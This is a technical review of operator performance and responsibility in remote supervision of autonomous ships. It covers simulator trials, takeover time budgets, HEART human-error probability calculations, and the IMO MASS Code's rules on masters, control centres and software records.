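These findings show what can go wrong, but not how often. Each scenario had a single operator, so the missed alarm was one event involving one person. Parts of the software were unfinished, and the researchers acknowledge that glitches affected performance. They did not run the same scenarios with fewer ships, so the trial cannot show that six were too many. In the operators' favour, a few sensed that a yellow flag was going to turn red.

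A later MUNIN trial makes the unfinished software a less convincing explanation. Man, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, built their shore desk on a complete ship's bridge system and tested it with six participants, who had to avoid collisions while handling smaller tasks such as checking whether an alarm was false. Slow decisions and lost ship sense remained problems. The researchers also found automation bias, a tendency to accept what the automation indicates over other evidence. When an unidentified object appeared at sea, participants took different actions. None of the trials ended in a collision, but people with similar training should not be improvising different responses to a basic navigation problem.

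Both MUNIN teams concluded that moving a ship's bridge ashore is the wrong approach. Bridge displays are designed for people who can also see and feel the ship, so operators ashore miss that information, however reliable each component is.

### The Norwegian takeover experiment

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested five conditions that a company running a shore centre can largely control. They randomly assigned participants to different combinations of these conditions (a randomised factorial design) to separate the effect of each.

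| Condition | The two versions | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or video gamers | Neither group did better than the other |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor, although monitoring time affected boredom |
| Ships supervised | One or three | Worse with three |
| Critical time window | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse without it |

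Each of the 32 participants had to step in twice. In the first event, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take control without being asked. This second event tested the response to a silent failure, the kind that the officers of the Royal Majesty missed. But all the participants faced the events in the same order, so by the second one they had already practised stepping in and had good reason to expect to do it again. Comparing the two events would therefore make a silent failure look easier to notice than it is.

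Participants did better with 60 seconds than with 20, so some of them needed more than 20 seconds, even though they were at a desk, fresh and expecting trouble. This gives a rough lower limit on the time an operator needs. It is compatible with Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate that an operator ashore needs less than a minute, but does not confirm it, because 60 seconds may still have been too few for some participants.

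Rødseth and Wennersberg object to having one person watch one ship continuously. Veitch and colleagues found only a small loss after half an hour of monitoring, which is mildly reassuring for active supervision over a short ferry crossing or a harbour approach. The result provides very little evidence about the fourth hour of an ocean watch, where the objection applies most.

Decision support helped, which fits other work. *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels* (Adnan, Wang and Perera, 2024) used a simulation case to demonstrate that operators may make suboptimal decisions in complex waters because their situational awareness is limited, and called for shore centres to provide more support. Engineers monitoring machinery also need this support. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) argued against treating situational awareness as a matter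 for navigators alone, and tested two support systems for people monitoring an engine room from shore.

This is in tension with the automation bias in the second MUNIN trial. An operator who relies on a support system will do better when its advice is right and may do worse when it is wrong, so a fair test needs both right and wrong advice. A company should count how often the system helps operators find the right manoeuvre and how often they follow its advice and make a bad one.

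### Gamers and navigators at the same desk

Veitch and colleagues compared people with and without a navigator's background at the same desk, which Jung and colleagues' study of operator training had not done. The navigators did not perform better, and both groups had skills useful for the task.

This is an interesting result, but a weak argument for hiring gamers. Five conditions with two versions each make $2^5 = 32$ combinations, the same as the number of participants. If the groups were equal, 16 navigators faced 16 gamers. By the usual standards, an experiment of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least

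$$d \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{16}} \approx 1$$

where $d$ is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread between individuals. A value of 1 is large. It would mean that the average navigator did better than about five gamers in six. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller advantage that would still matter to a shipping company.

The same calculation applies to the small effect of monitoring time, so neither result proves that there is no difference. The effects of the number of ships, the time window and decision support are more convincing because they were large enough to detect in such a small group.

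An earlier version of the work also suggests caution. Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), under the same title and with the same number of participants, reported that background did matter in combination with the number of ships and decision support, and that it favoured gamers. The published article dropped that advantage. Findings about combinations rest on eight people or fewer in each cell, and five conditions can form ten different pairs. If researchers test ten pairs at the usual five per cent level and none of them really matters, the probability of at least one false positive is

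$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The published conclusion, that neither group excelled, is the safer one.

The task also covered only part of the job. Somebody who has played a lot of games may be quick at reading several screens and acting within 60 seconds, but that skill does not help much in judging whether a damaged ship is losing stability or guessing what a fishing boat will do next. A navigator's training might also matter most when the support system is wrong. For now, the experiment gives companies a reason to test speed and divided attention in experienced captains as well as new recruits, but no reason to drop the requirement for sea experience.

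### How many ships can one operator watch?

Both sets of trials are sometimes relevant to the same staffing decision, but neither establishes how many ships one operator can safely supervise. Veitch and colleagues compared one ship with three and found worse results with three. In the MUNIN trials, every operator had six ships, so there was no comparison with a smaller number.

The Norwegian comparison is the stronger evidence, because the researchers varied the number of ships and assigned it at random. It does not show where the decline begins. Performance might fall as soon as there is a second ship, or hold up with two and drop sharply with three. Worse performance may also still be safe enough. A company might accept a drop from 99 timely responses in 100 with one ship to 98 with three, but it should not accept a drop from 90 to 70.

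The MUNIN trial also makes Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate look optimistic, because the estimate relies on colleagues to take over the harder cases. Colleagues were available in the trial, but bringing them into the problem took time. They help most when the first operator can hand over a whole ship and return to the other five, and least when both have to work on one ship while nobody watches the rest.

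The number of ships is also a poor measure of workload. An operator supervising six bulk carriers in mid-ocean may have nothing to do all night, but one operator cannot directly control two ferries approaching a quay at the same time. A limit on how many ships may be in demanding waters at once would be more useful than a limit on the total number supervised. An experiment could test this by keeping the number of ships at six and varying how many of them meet traffic at the same time.

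### Volunteers, short sessions and expected alarms

Researchers often use students in simulator experiments because working officers are hard to book. Students are good enough for some questions, such as whether people notice a silent red flag while busy with another ship, because officers share the same ordinary limits of attention. Testing whether a proposed turn is wise requires participants who know enough about ship handling to judge it.

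MUNIN avoided this problem by recruiting qualified seafarers, but they had only a few hours' experience of the shore desk. Some of their trouble probably came from unfamiliarity, and trained operators would have handled the screens better. But training would not have let them feel the deck move or hear the engine. The alarm failures also had little to do with experience, because the operators could not respond to alarms that never appeared.

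Short sessions make the results too favourable. The longest monitoring period in the Norwegian experiment was 30 minutes, but a watch at sea commonly lasts four hours, and a night shift ashore might last longer. Laboratory volunteers are also usually better rested than the officers on the McCain, who had slept for about five hours. A company cannot use these results to choose the length of a shift.

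Trust also takes longer than half an hour to develop. In their work on future remote centres for electric car ferries, Man and Persson name trust, situational awareness and workload as central subjects of earlier research. The crew of the Royal Majesty learned over many voyages to take a steady map as a sign of a good position. An operator who has seen the software handle 500 crossings will probably check the next one less carefully than a volunteer who first saw the software that morning.

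Volunteers expect an alarm because they know that something will happen before the session ends. This is the most serious of the three limitations for anyone who wants to use the measured times. If volunteers get one event in 30 minutes and a real operator gets one in an eight-hour shift, the event is 16 times rarer at work. The real operator may be talking to a colleague, filling in a log or looking at the wrong ship. Real operators should therefore take longer to notice an alarm than volunteers do, and they would miss some alarms that volunteers catch.

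Expecting trouble distorts the comparisons less than the absolute response times. Volunteers with three ships expected it just as much as those with one, so the difference between them is probably real. The effect of monitoring time is the exception, because expecting an event keeps a bored person watching. Working shore centres could measure operators' responses better than any laboratory by inserting unannounced test alarms into ordinary shifts, including at the end of a night shift. The alarms would have to be harmless and clearly separate from the real ship's controls.

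### What captains remember about being called

Ordinary ships already have something like passive supervision. The captain sleeps or works elsewhere until the officer of the watch calls, and then has to understand a situation already under way. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, September 2025) surveyed 47 master mariners about such calls. Common reasons for calling included collision threats, technical failures, heavy traffic and bad weather, much the same problems that the MUNIN team chose for its scenarios.

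The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. For their most stressful call, they remembered taking an average of 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 minutes available, which left five minutes to act.

The longer estimates matter more than the averages. Nine of the 47 captains said they would need five minutes in an emergency, and the longest estimate, ten minutes, exceeded the average time available in the most stressful calls. Wróbel and colleagues point out that a ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes. The estimates were almost unrelated to experience, so a company could not solve the problem by choosing more experienced captains.

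The captains gave these times from memory, and people remember the length of a crisis badly. The times also include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a desk does not make, so they cannot replace times measured ashore. The answers about alarms are more useful, because captains can remember whether something helped even if they cannot remember how long things took.

Captains answered this question for 37 stressful calls. They found the officer's explanation effective in 27 of them, but the bridge's alarms and messages effective in only 18. In 11, they said that the alarms did not help them understand the situation. An officer can explain, for example, that the other ship turned unexpectedly, that two radio calls got no reply and that about four minutes are left. A remote operator taking over from software does not get this explanation and has to start with the alarms and messages.

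Software could supply some of this information when it requests help, by showing what it has detected, what it has already tried and its estimate of how long a safe manoeuvre will remain possible. This would be close to what the MUNIN participants wanted when they asked for more than a coloured flag. Captains also seem to need to know how much time they have. They took about as long to respond to their most stressful call as to their most recent one, and Wróbel and colleagues suggest that they could judge the urgency only once they had reached the bridge.

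### The time budget

All these results fit into a simple sum. Let $T_{\text{available}}$ be the time from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment at which an action can still prevent the accident. The operator can succeed only if

$$T_{\text{available}} > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

The last term is the time it takes to give the order and for the ship to receive it. The right-hand side does not include the ship's own time to turn or stop, because that time already determines the last effective moment.

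Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition for leaving automation unwatched is a version of this sum. It implies that the automation must alert the operator before it reaches its limits. For example, software that can handle traffic up to a certain density must alert the operator while the traffic is still below that density. They call this "constrained autonomy", since the automation is used only in the part of its range from which an operator can still take over in time.

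The work can be divided between people and automation in three modes. In the constrained autonomous mode, the automation can predict far enough ahead that the operator may do other things. If the automation can steer the ship but cannot predict how long it will continue to cope, the operator has to keep paying attention, but may leave the desk for short periods at their own judgement. Outside the conditions the automation was designed for, the operator is in control and has to be able to act immediately. A ship may pass through all three modes on one voyage, so the number of ships an operator can handle may change within the hour.

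Suppose that a remotely supervised ship and another vessel are closing at 20 knots, and the system raises an alert when they are one nautical mile apart. They will meet in

$$\frac{1}{20}\ \text{hour} = 180\ \text{seconds}$$

The ship needs to begin its turn 90 seconds before contact, when the vessels are half a mile apart. That leaves the operator 90 seconds to notice, understand, decide and give the order. An operator who does this in 60 seconds succeeds with 30 seconds to spare.

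If the alert comes just as the operator starts a 60-second task on another ship, and the operator finishes that task first, the response takes 120 seconds in all. The order then comes 60 seconds before contact, when the vessels are about 620 metres apart. The turn starts 30 seconds too late, even though the operator worked as fast as before and made the right decision. The alert would have had to come 210 seconds before contact, at 1.17 nautical miles, just for the time available to equal the time needed.

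A company that tests its operators on one ship at a time would miss this failure, because it would record a reliable response of 60 seconds against a limit of 90. Once an operator has a second ship, a designer who wants to demonstrate the "ample time" that the MASS Code requires would have to add waiting time to the response time.

How often would such a delay occur? An alert that arrives near the end of the other task does no harm, because the operator has 30 seconds to spare. It comes too late only if the other task began within the previous 30 seconds. If each of the other ships needs the operator for 60 seconds once an hour, at random times, the share of alerts that the operator answers too late is roughly

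$$\frac{30\,(n-1)}{3600}$$

where $n$ is the number of ships. With three ships it is 1.7 per cent, or one alert in 60. With six it is 4.2 per cent, or one in 24. If each ship needs attention three times an hour, the share for six ships rises to about one in eight. Requests that cluster, as they would in fog, would make the result worse.

Interrupting the other task would remove the wait only if the operator notices the new alert and can tell that it is more urgent. In MUNIN, an operator absorbed in one problem missed the alarm for another. A sound and a display of the time remaining would be useful here. A supervisor who sees both alerts could also send one to a colleague straight away.

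Delay on the data link reduces the available time twice, because the picture arrives late and the order then takes time to reach the ship. A two-second delay each way takes up four seconds, which is tolerable in a 90-second window but is a fifth of a 20-second one. The response time also varies. If it averages 60 seconds, many responses will take longer, which is why Rødseth and Wennersberg use the maximum time instead of the average. Reliability analysts also treat a shortage of time as multiplying the probability of a mistake, even when the operator has just enough time to finish.

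### When the emergencies come from one ship

An operator can run out of time with a single ship if several things go wrong on it. In *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) study a sequence that includes a person overboard and a fire on a ferry with no crew, in which the shore centre has to coordinate with rescue services and passengers. The operator has to handle these tasks one at a time, just as with two ships, and cannot steer back towards a person in the water while explaining to frightened passengers where to stand. Assigning one operator to each ferry would not solve this, because both tasks come from the same ferry.

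Dividing the work between two operators can save time. *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios on Small MASS* (Bram, Costa and colleagues, 2025) compares a small ferry that has one operator on board with one that also has an operator ashore. With two people, one could keep the person in the water in sight while the other calls for help and watches the traffic. If each task takes 60 seconds, they finish in one minute instead of two.

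The person on board and the operator on shore save that minute only if they have agreed beforehand who does what. If each assumes the other has called the rescue services, nobody calls. If they first have to discuss it, the discussion uses up some of the same limited time.

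## Putting numbers on operator failure

An operator who has 90 seconds for a task that takes 60 can still get it wrong. A time budget does not show how often this will happen, so engineers estimate it with human reliability analysis, which can give each task in a job a human error probability. A probability of 0.01 means one expected failure in every 100 attempts.

RBAT does not assign a probability to the first failure. Such an estimate can still help an analyst check whether an operator is reliable enough to count as a safeguard, which implies that the operator fails at most about one time in ten.

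### People in formal safety assessment

IMO uses formal safety assessment to support its rule-making. The process has five steps: identify the hazards, analyse the risks, look for ways to control them, compare costs and benefits, and recommend a decision. The 2018 version of the guidelines has an appendix on human reliability analysis, which is used mainly in the first three steps. Analysts first identify hazards that involve people and outline the main tasks. They then study the critical tasks in detail and, where necessary, estimate error probabilities. Finally, they look for measures that would make the errors rarer or less harmful.

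Expressing operator failure as a probability allows it to be compared with equipment failure. Suppose a ship's main steering control fails once in ten years, and the remote operator fails to restore control one time in five. The ship is then left without steering about once in 50 years. Halving either the equipment's failure rate or the operator's would make this half as frequent, so a rule-maker can compare the costs of more reliable equipment and better training.

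The guidelines may change. The Maritime Safety Committee invited proposals to improve them, and Germany and IACS responded with *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024).

### How HEART works

One widely used method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). Jerry Williams, a British human factors specialist, proposed it in 1985 and developed it in a 1986 paper. It is quick to use and is not specific to one industry.

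The analyst first matches the task to one of nine general types, each with a basic failure probability. The table gives six of these types, as listed by Navas de Maya, Komianos and colleagues (2022) in *A practical application of the Hierarchical Task Analysis (HTA)*.

| Type of task | Basic failure probability |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
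| Restoring a system in a single attempt without supervision or procedures | 0.26 |
| Complex task that requires a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practised, rapid task that requires little skill | 0.02 |
| Restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |

The analyst then looks through a list of 38 adverse conditions, such as noise or lack of time, and picks those that apply. Each has a multiplier, which is the most it could raise the probability of failure. Because conditions are rarely at their worst, the analyst also judges what proportion of the full effect applies, from 0 to 1. If $P_0$ is the basic probability, $M_i$ the maximum multiplier for a condition and $a_i$ the proportion, the estimate is

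$$P = P_0 \times \prod_i \left[(M_i - 1)\,a_i + 1\right]$$

A condition with a proportion of 0 gives a factor of 1 and changes nothing. A proportion of 1 gives the full multiplier.

### The strongest conditions on the list

The three largest multipliers correspond closely to the three conditions in the European method.

| Condition in HEART | Maximum multiplier | What the operator lacks |
|---|---|---|
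| Unfamiliarity with a situation that is important but rare or new | 17 | Knowledge |
| Too little time to detect and correct an error | 11 | Time |
| A signal that is hard to distinguish from the noise around it | 10 | Information |

*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016), a later review of the method, also lists the values of 17 and 11. The value of 10 comes from Williams's original list and is not among the six values the review changed.

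Other influences on operators have much smaller multipliers. Bell and Williams put boredom at about 1.4 and the loss of a full day's sleep at 1.2. They added distraction to the list with an upper limit of 4, although they had expected a larger effect. They also added time of day. People are most reliable at around 16:00 and least reliable at around 03:00, when they are about 2.4 times as likely to make an error. These smaller multipliers give some support to the European method's choice of three conditions, although a weak influence present on every shift can cause more failures than a strong but rare one.

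HEART's conditions match information failures least well. A small boat lost in radar clutter fits the condition for a weak signal in noise, but the Royal Majesty's officers had a clear, steady display that was wrong. The nearest condition for that may be a mismatch between perceived and real risk, which has a multiplier of only 4. An analyst using HEART would therefore rate a convincing false position as less dangerous than a noisy picture. The accident suggests the false position is more dangerous, because a noisy picture at least gives the operator a reason to check.

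Knowledge affects the result in two places. Without a procedure, the basic probability of failing to restore a system is 0.26 instead of 0.003, about 87 times higher. No multiplier on the list is nearly as large. The analyst therefore has to decide early whether the operator has a usable procedure, because 0.003 is the wrong starting point if the written one omits a step.

### An operator restores control

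In an invented case, a remote operator loses the main steering control of a ship in a busy channel and has to switch to a backup by following a written procedure. The basic probability of operator failure is 0.003.

The operator has practised the switch in a simulator but never done it on a real ship. The nearest danger is a few minutes away, and the alert arrives along with several less important ones. The proportions below are assumptions chosen for illustration.

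| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Assumed proportion | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | 17 | 0.2 | $16 \times 0.2 + 1 = 4.2$ |
| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.4 | $10 \times 0.4 + 1 = 5$ |
| Poor signal against noise | 10 | 0.3 | $9 \times 0.3 + 1 = 3.7$ |

The probability of failure is

$$0.003 \times 4.2 \times 5 \times 3.7 \approx 0.23$$

or nearly one in four. None of the conditions is even half as bad as it could be, but together they make failure 78 times as likely. This operator falls well short of the one-in-ten standard behind RBAT's credit for a safeguard.

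If the ship loses steering in open water instead, with plenty of time, the factor of 5 disappears:

$$0.003 \times 4.2 \times 3.7 \approx 0.047$$

With the same training and screens, the operator now fails about once in 21 attempts, which meets the standard. A company could get this result by having the automation alert the operator earlier or by keeping the ship further from danger. But the margin is small. If this failure probability of 0.047 applies to late afternoon, the multiplier for time of day raises it to 0.11 at three in the morning, just over the limit.

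### How much depends on the assumptions

The proportion of 0.2 for unfamiliarity is a guess. Someone who thinks the simulator practice was very realistic might choose 0.1, which lowers the first result from 0.23 to 0.14. If they think it means little in a real emergency, they might choose 0.4, which raises the result to 0.41. Both choices are easy to defend, but the estimated probability of failure is almost three times as high with the second.

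The basic probability is uncertain too. Williams gave a range of 0.0008 to 0.007 for this type of task, so with the original proportions the result could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.54. The operator is an acceptable safeguard at the lower end of that range but fails more often than not at the upper end.

HEART is more useful for comparing remedies, because the basic probability then cancels out. Removing the time shortage divides the probability of failure by five, whether the basic probability is 0.0008 or 0.007. Removing the unfamiliarity divides it by 4.2, so giving the operator more time looks slightly better than training. But this ranking also depends on the proportions the analyst chose, and training would have ranked first if the proportion for unfamiliarity had been above 0.25.

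Some of these differences disappear when the analyst converts the probabilities into a risk level. The Japan Ship Technology Research Association and National Maritime Research Institute's *Risk analysis procedure for MASS* allows workshops to score how often an accident scenario occurs on an index from 1 to 7. Each step up means ten times as often, and an event expected once in ten years on one ship scores 5. Suppose steering control fails once in ten years. The ship is then left without steering 0.023 times a year with the time shortage and 0.0047 times a year without it, which score 4.4 and 3.7. Both round to 4, so a table with whole-number scores would show no benefit from making the operator five times as reliable.

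### Estimates for remote operators

Analysts need a list of what remote operators do and how they can fail before they can estimate probabilities of failure. Marilia Ramos, Ingrid Utne and Ali Mosleh made such a list for collision avoidance in *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* (2019). *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) counts 22 human errors in their work. For example, an operator may fail to recognise an object or find the source of an alert, misread information, or send a command too late or to the wrong ship. Ramos, Utne and Mosleh offered their conclusions as a starting point for a human reliability analysis and did not assign probabilities to the errors.

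Ramos and colleagues then developed a method for analysing the operator and the software together, in *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2020). The analyst diagrams the possible sequences of events and turns each event into tasks for the human or the software. The analyst then divides the tasks until each involves only gathering information, deciding or acting, and it is clear which tasks depend on the other agent. This makes it easier to see, for example, that an operator cannot respond to a takeover request that the software never sent.

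The number of errors on such a list depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the work. An earlier study by Cheng's team listed 190 errors for remotely operated ships, compared with the 22 in the 2019 paper. If an analyst gave every error a probability of 0.003 and treated them as independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.997^{22} \approx 0.06 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - 0.997^{190} \approx 0.43$$

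The operator is just as reliable in the second case. The analyst has only divided the work into smaller steps without lowering the failure probability assigned to each step.

Cheng and colleagues estimated probabilities from experimental data. As in the Norwegian takeover experiment, navigators and gamers supervised a simulation, in this case of milliAmpere2, a small autonomous ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The researchers counted how often each outcome occurred under each set of conditions and put the results into a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects through conditional probabilities. An analyst can use the network to estimate how likely a failure is under given conditions, or to work back from a failure to its likely causes.

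Available time had the largest effect on how well participants took over, followed by task complexity and whether they got a warning. Experience had no significant effect. In HEART, by contrast, unfamiliarity has a larger multiplier than lack of time. The two results are compatible because HEART's condition concerns familiarity with the situation, not years at sea, and a captain may be as new as a gamer to taking over a ferry from software.

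Other studies rely on expert judgement instead. *A hybrid human reliability analysis approach* combines it with a Bayesian network and CREAM, an older method that starts from the operator's working conditions and how much control they allow. It estimates human reliability at 0.888 for a ship controlled from shore with no crew on board, so the operator fails about 11 per cent of the time.

That figure is close to RBAT's one in ten, but RBAT's credit applies to one safeguard when the ship needs it, whereas 0.888 covers remote operation as a whole. If the operation consisted of ten equally difficult and independent tasks, the operator would fail at each only about 1.2 per cent of the time.

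*Prediction Model of Human Error Probability in Autonomous Cargo Ships* covers emergencies handled from a shore control centre. It uses THERP, a method from the nuclear industry in which the analyst draws a tree that branches at each action into success and failure. A Bayesian network built on this tree then shows how the errors and their causes are connected.

Analysts also still use HEART for crewed ships. *Human error probability in ship ballast water management systems* (2026) applies it to the equipment that treats ballast water. Banning interruptions to the operator for short periods is one of the measures that substantially lower the estimated error probability. A shore centre could adopt the same rule for handovers, provided that urgent alerts from other ships still get through.

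### Expert guesses and borrowed data

These methods can be criticised because much of the result comes from the analysts' opinions. In the fire study by Navas de Maya and colleagues, for example, four specialists discussed how a passenger ship's crew responds to a fire and matched each possible error to a HEART task type. The six most likely errors all had a probability of 0.16, which is the basic HEART figure for a complex task, so the number followed from the specialists' decision to class those tasks as complex. The study can help a ferry company decide which tasks to practise, but it is not evidence that crews fail at them 16 per cent of the time.

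Experts have even less evidence for remote ships, because few have watched a remote operator handle an emergency. Analysts using HEART must write down each assumption, which at least lets others challenge it. An authority can ask why a company chose 0.2 for unfamiliarity and how the result would change at 0.4, which it could not do if the company had only stated that the operator would cope.

The multipliers have better support than the proportions, but that support is uneven. Bell and Williams searched some 25,000 papers, abstracts and web sources and found only 180 papers that met their standard. A study needed at least ten participants per experimental condition, people representative of the working population, and usable error counts, so studies that measured only reaction time did not qualify. They judged 32 of the 38 conditions fit for purpose, but that total includes conditions on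 which they found no new evidence either way, and Williams was reviewing his own method.

Bell and Williams argue that only the size of each effect is still in doubt, not its existence or its rank among the others. This is another reason to trust comparisons between remedies more than a single probability.

Most of the methods also come from other industries, particularly nuclear power. *Review of human error assessment methods* (de Abreu, Martins and colleagues, 2023) compared HEART, THERP, CREAM, TESEO and SPAR-H for use in remote control centres. It checked how each one treats four problems that are likely ashore: too much information, poor situational awareness, loss of skills and boredom. Only HEART put numbers on all four, and its coverage of situational awareness was partial. The review concluded that HEART may be an adequate foundation, but that any method for these ships needs checking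 against real data.

Operators in a shore centre, like those in a power station's control room, watch screens for hours and occasionally have to act quickly. Unlike a power station, a ship moves, and shore centre operators may have to find out which of six ships has raised the alarm.

Researchers have adapted HEART to ships in a method called SOHRA (Shipboard Operation Human Reliability Analysis), which keeps the general task types but uses error-producing conditions specific to marine work. *Estimation of human error probabilities in marine safety services* applies SOHRA to inspections of lifeboats and the cranes that launch them, including inspections with remote support. The marine-specific conditions answer part of the objection, but SOHRA does not supply data on people who take over a moving ship from software.

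### When one condition causes another

HEART multiplies the factors as if the conditions were independent, but an operator who does not know the procedure will also run short of time looking for it. On the John S. McCain, the crew used up most of their three minutes because they did not understand the console. An analyst who entered both unfamiliarity and lack of time for that crew might count the same problem twice.

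This can also distort the choice of remedy. In the invented case, removing only the unfamiliarity lowers the probability of failure from 0.23 to 0.056. If the operator is short of time only because of the unfamiliarity, training removes both conditions and lowers the probability to 0.011. The standard calculation would then understate the benefit of training, because its estimate of the remaining probability of failure would be about five times too high.

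Multiplication can even produce impossible results. With all three conditions at their worst, the formula gives

$$0.003 \times 17 \times 11 \times 10 = 5.61$$

which cannot be a probability. Users of TESEO treat any result above 1 as certain failure. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with several adverse conditions. If $F$ is the product of all the factors, the corrected probability is

$$P = \frac{P_0 F}{P_0 (F - 1) + 1}$$

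The correction gives 0.85 for the worst case and 0.19, instead of 0.23, for the invented operator. It keeps the result below 1 but does not remove any double counting.

A Bayesian network handles the problem better because it can hold a separate probability for each combination of conditions. Cheng and colleagues found that boredom had no significant effect on its own but did in combination with the available time. HEART would apply the same factor for boredom however much time the operator had. But a Bayesian network needs a lot of data. With only a few trials for each combination, one person's slip can change an estimate from 0 to 25 per cent.

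### How many trials would be enough?

Cheng and colleagues call the data on autonomous ships extremely scarce, and de Abreu and colleagues expect no useful accident records in the near or medium term. Both teams recommend using simulators instead. Whether a simulator can supply enough data depends on how small a probability the company wants to demonstrate.

Suppose that operators complete a task $n$ times without a failure. To be 95 per cent confident that the true probability of failure is below $p$, the company needs

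$$(1 - p)^n \le 0.05$$

Demonstrating a failure probability of $p = 0.003$, the basic figure in the invented case, takes about 1,000 successful trials in a row, more than most companies could run. For $p = 0.1$, the standard behind RBAT's credit, 29 are enough. A company could run those in a few weeks and would not need to estimate any multipliers.

The trials would have to include different operators, night shifts and unexpected alarms, or the result would be too favourable. If one operator failed, the company would need 46 trials in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

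## Who is responsible when a remote operator fails

Even an operator with a perfect record in trials will sometimes fail at work. If the failure causes a collision, the victims will want compensation, and a prosecutor may want to charge somebody. The MASS Code makes the master responsible for operating the ship safely, but it has no rules on who pays or whom a court can punish.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | Main source of the rules |
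|---|---|---|
| Operational responsibility | Who has to run the ship safely? | MASS Code, SOLAS, the company's safety management system |
| Accountability for software | Who has to explain and correct what the software did? | MASS Code, contracts |
| Civil liability | Who pays for the damage? | Liability conventions, national law, contracts |
| Criminal liability | Whom can a court punish? | National criminal law |

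The shipowner normally pays for a collision, even if they have never seen the control room, but the remote operator may be the only person to face criminal charges. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Neves da Luz separates the master's operational duty from accountability for software and from legal liability, and notes that the Code does not settle liability. The law firm Hill Dickinson agrees in its briefing *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026) that liability is outside the Code. A court could still treat the Code as evidence of what a careful company would have done, even though compliance is voluntary.

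### The master

In paragraph 8.7.3, the International Maritime Organization calls for a human master who is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. Under chapter 14, this responsibility applies at all times. The master may work in a remote operations centre if nobody is on board. If anyone is on board, even a technician repairing a pump, the master should be on board too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment.

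The master of an uncrewed ship may be someone other than the remote operator steering it, and might be in another room. The Code gives the master some control over how the ship is operated. The master approves the voyage plan before the navigation system uses it, should receive alerts at all times, and keeps overriding authority under the company's safety management system.

IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records an agreement that masters may delegate certain tasks but never their overriding responsibility and authority. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026) states that the Committee later saw no need for separate provisions on delegation "at this stage". A master who gives the watch to a poorly trained operator therefore remains responsible for the ship, but the Code has no test of whether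 the decision to delegate was reasonable.

Shift work also makes it harder to decide who is responsible. One view in the joint group was that changing masters with every watch, although common at ferry companies, could make it hard for them to exercise their authority. If a new master takes over at 08:00 and the ship collides at 08:05, the previous master probably chose the course and speed. The Code's rule that an incoming master needs time to become familiar with the ship helps only if the master can refuse command until ready.

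The Code also leaves open whether one master may command several ships at once. An earlier meeting of the joint group supported the idea in principle. The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a German draft from March 2025, suggested postponing the question until governments had tried out the Code. The adopted manning chapter allows each ship only one master at a time but does not limit each master to one ship. A master with six ships would be responsible for all of them, even if two needed help at the same time.

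### The company and the centre

The company that operates the ship should extend its safety management system to remote and autonomous operation and make sure the centre follows it. The company should also document how it divides the work with the ship and the centre. Its procedures for looking after staff should take account of emotional pressure and stress.

Alternatively, Section 11.3 allows a separate management company to run one or more centres under its own safety management system, if the national authority agrees. The management company needs a document of compliance, as well as a certificate for each centre. Its system should supplement the shipping company's and keep the ship as safe as the shipping company's system requires.

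The word "supplement" suggests that the shipping company's instructions take priority, but section 11.3 has no express rule for a conflict. If one manual required the operator to call the master before taking over and the other required taking over first, the operator would have to choose between them in an emergency.

The centre may also be outside the country where the ship is registered. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the flag state must exercise effective control over its ships, but its inspectors have no automatic right to enter a control room abroad. The IMO report notes that the flag state and the host state would need to agree arrangements for this. One delegation wanted the report to define clearly how far the flag state's jurisdiction over such a centre extends, but the group did not take this further.

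### Software and its records

Under paragraph 10.5, organisations that develop, deploy or operate software should have ways to account for it. Auditors should be able to examine the software and trace it to these organisations. This helps investigators find out who made a faulty display. Whether the maker has to pay depends on contracts and product liability law.

Section 9.10 covers the evidence. Systems should log enough detail to fully reconstruct the ship's operation, including remote operation and automated decisions. National authorities and accident investigators should get the data on request.

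A log of the ship's sensors alone could be misleading. If the ship detected a boat at 14:00:00 but the display ashore showed it 15 seconds later, the sensor log would make the operator look 15 seconds slower to react than they were. Companies should record what each screen showed and when, with synchronised clocks on the ship and ashore. An authority could demand this as part of a "complete record", but section 9.10 does not mention it.

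The minimum storage period of 30 days may also be too short for civil claims, because an injured party generally has two years to sue under the 1910 Collision Convention. Investigators would normally secure the data soon after a serious accident, but a company could delete the records of earlier near misses, and those records might show that it knew about the late display. Section 9.10 also doesn't give the operator a right of access to the log, which the operator may need as a defence.

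### Who pays for a collision

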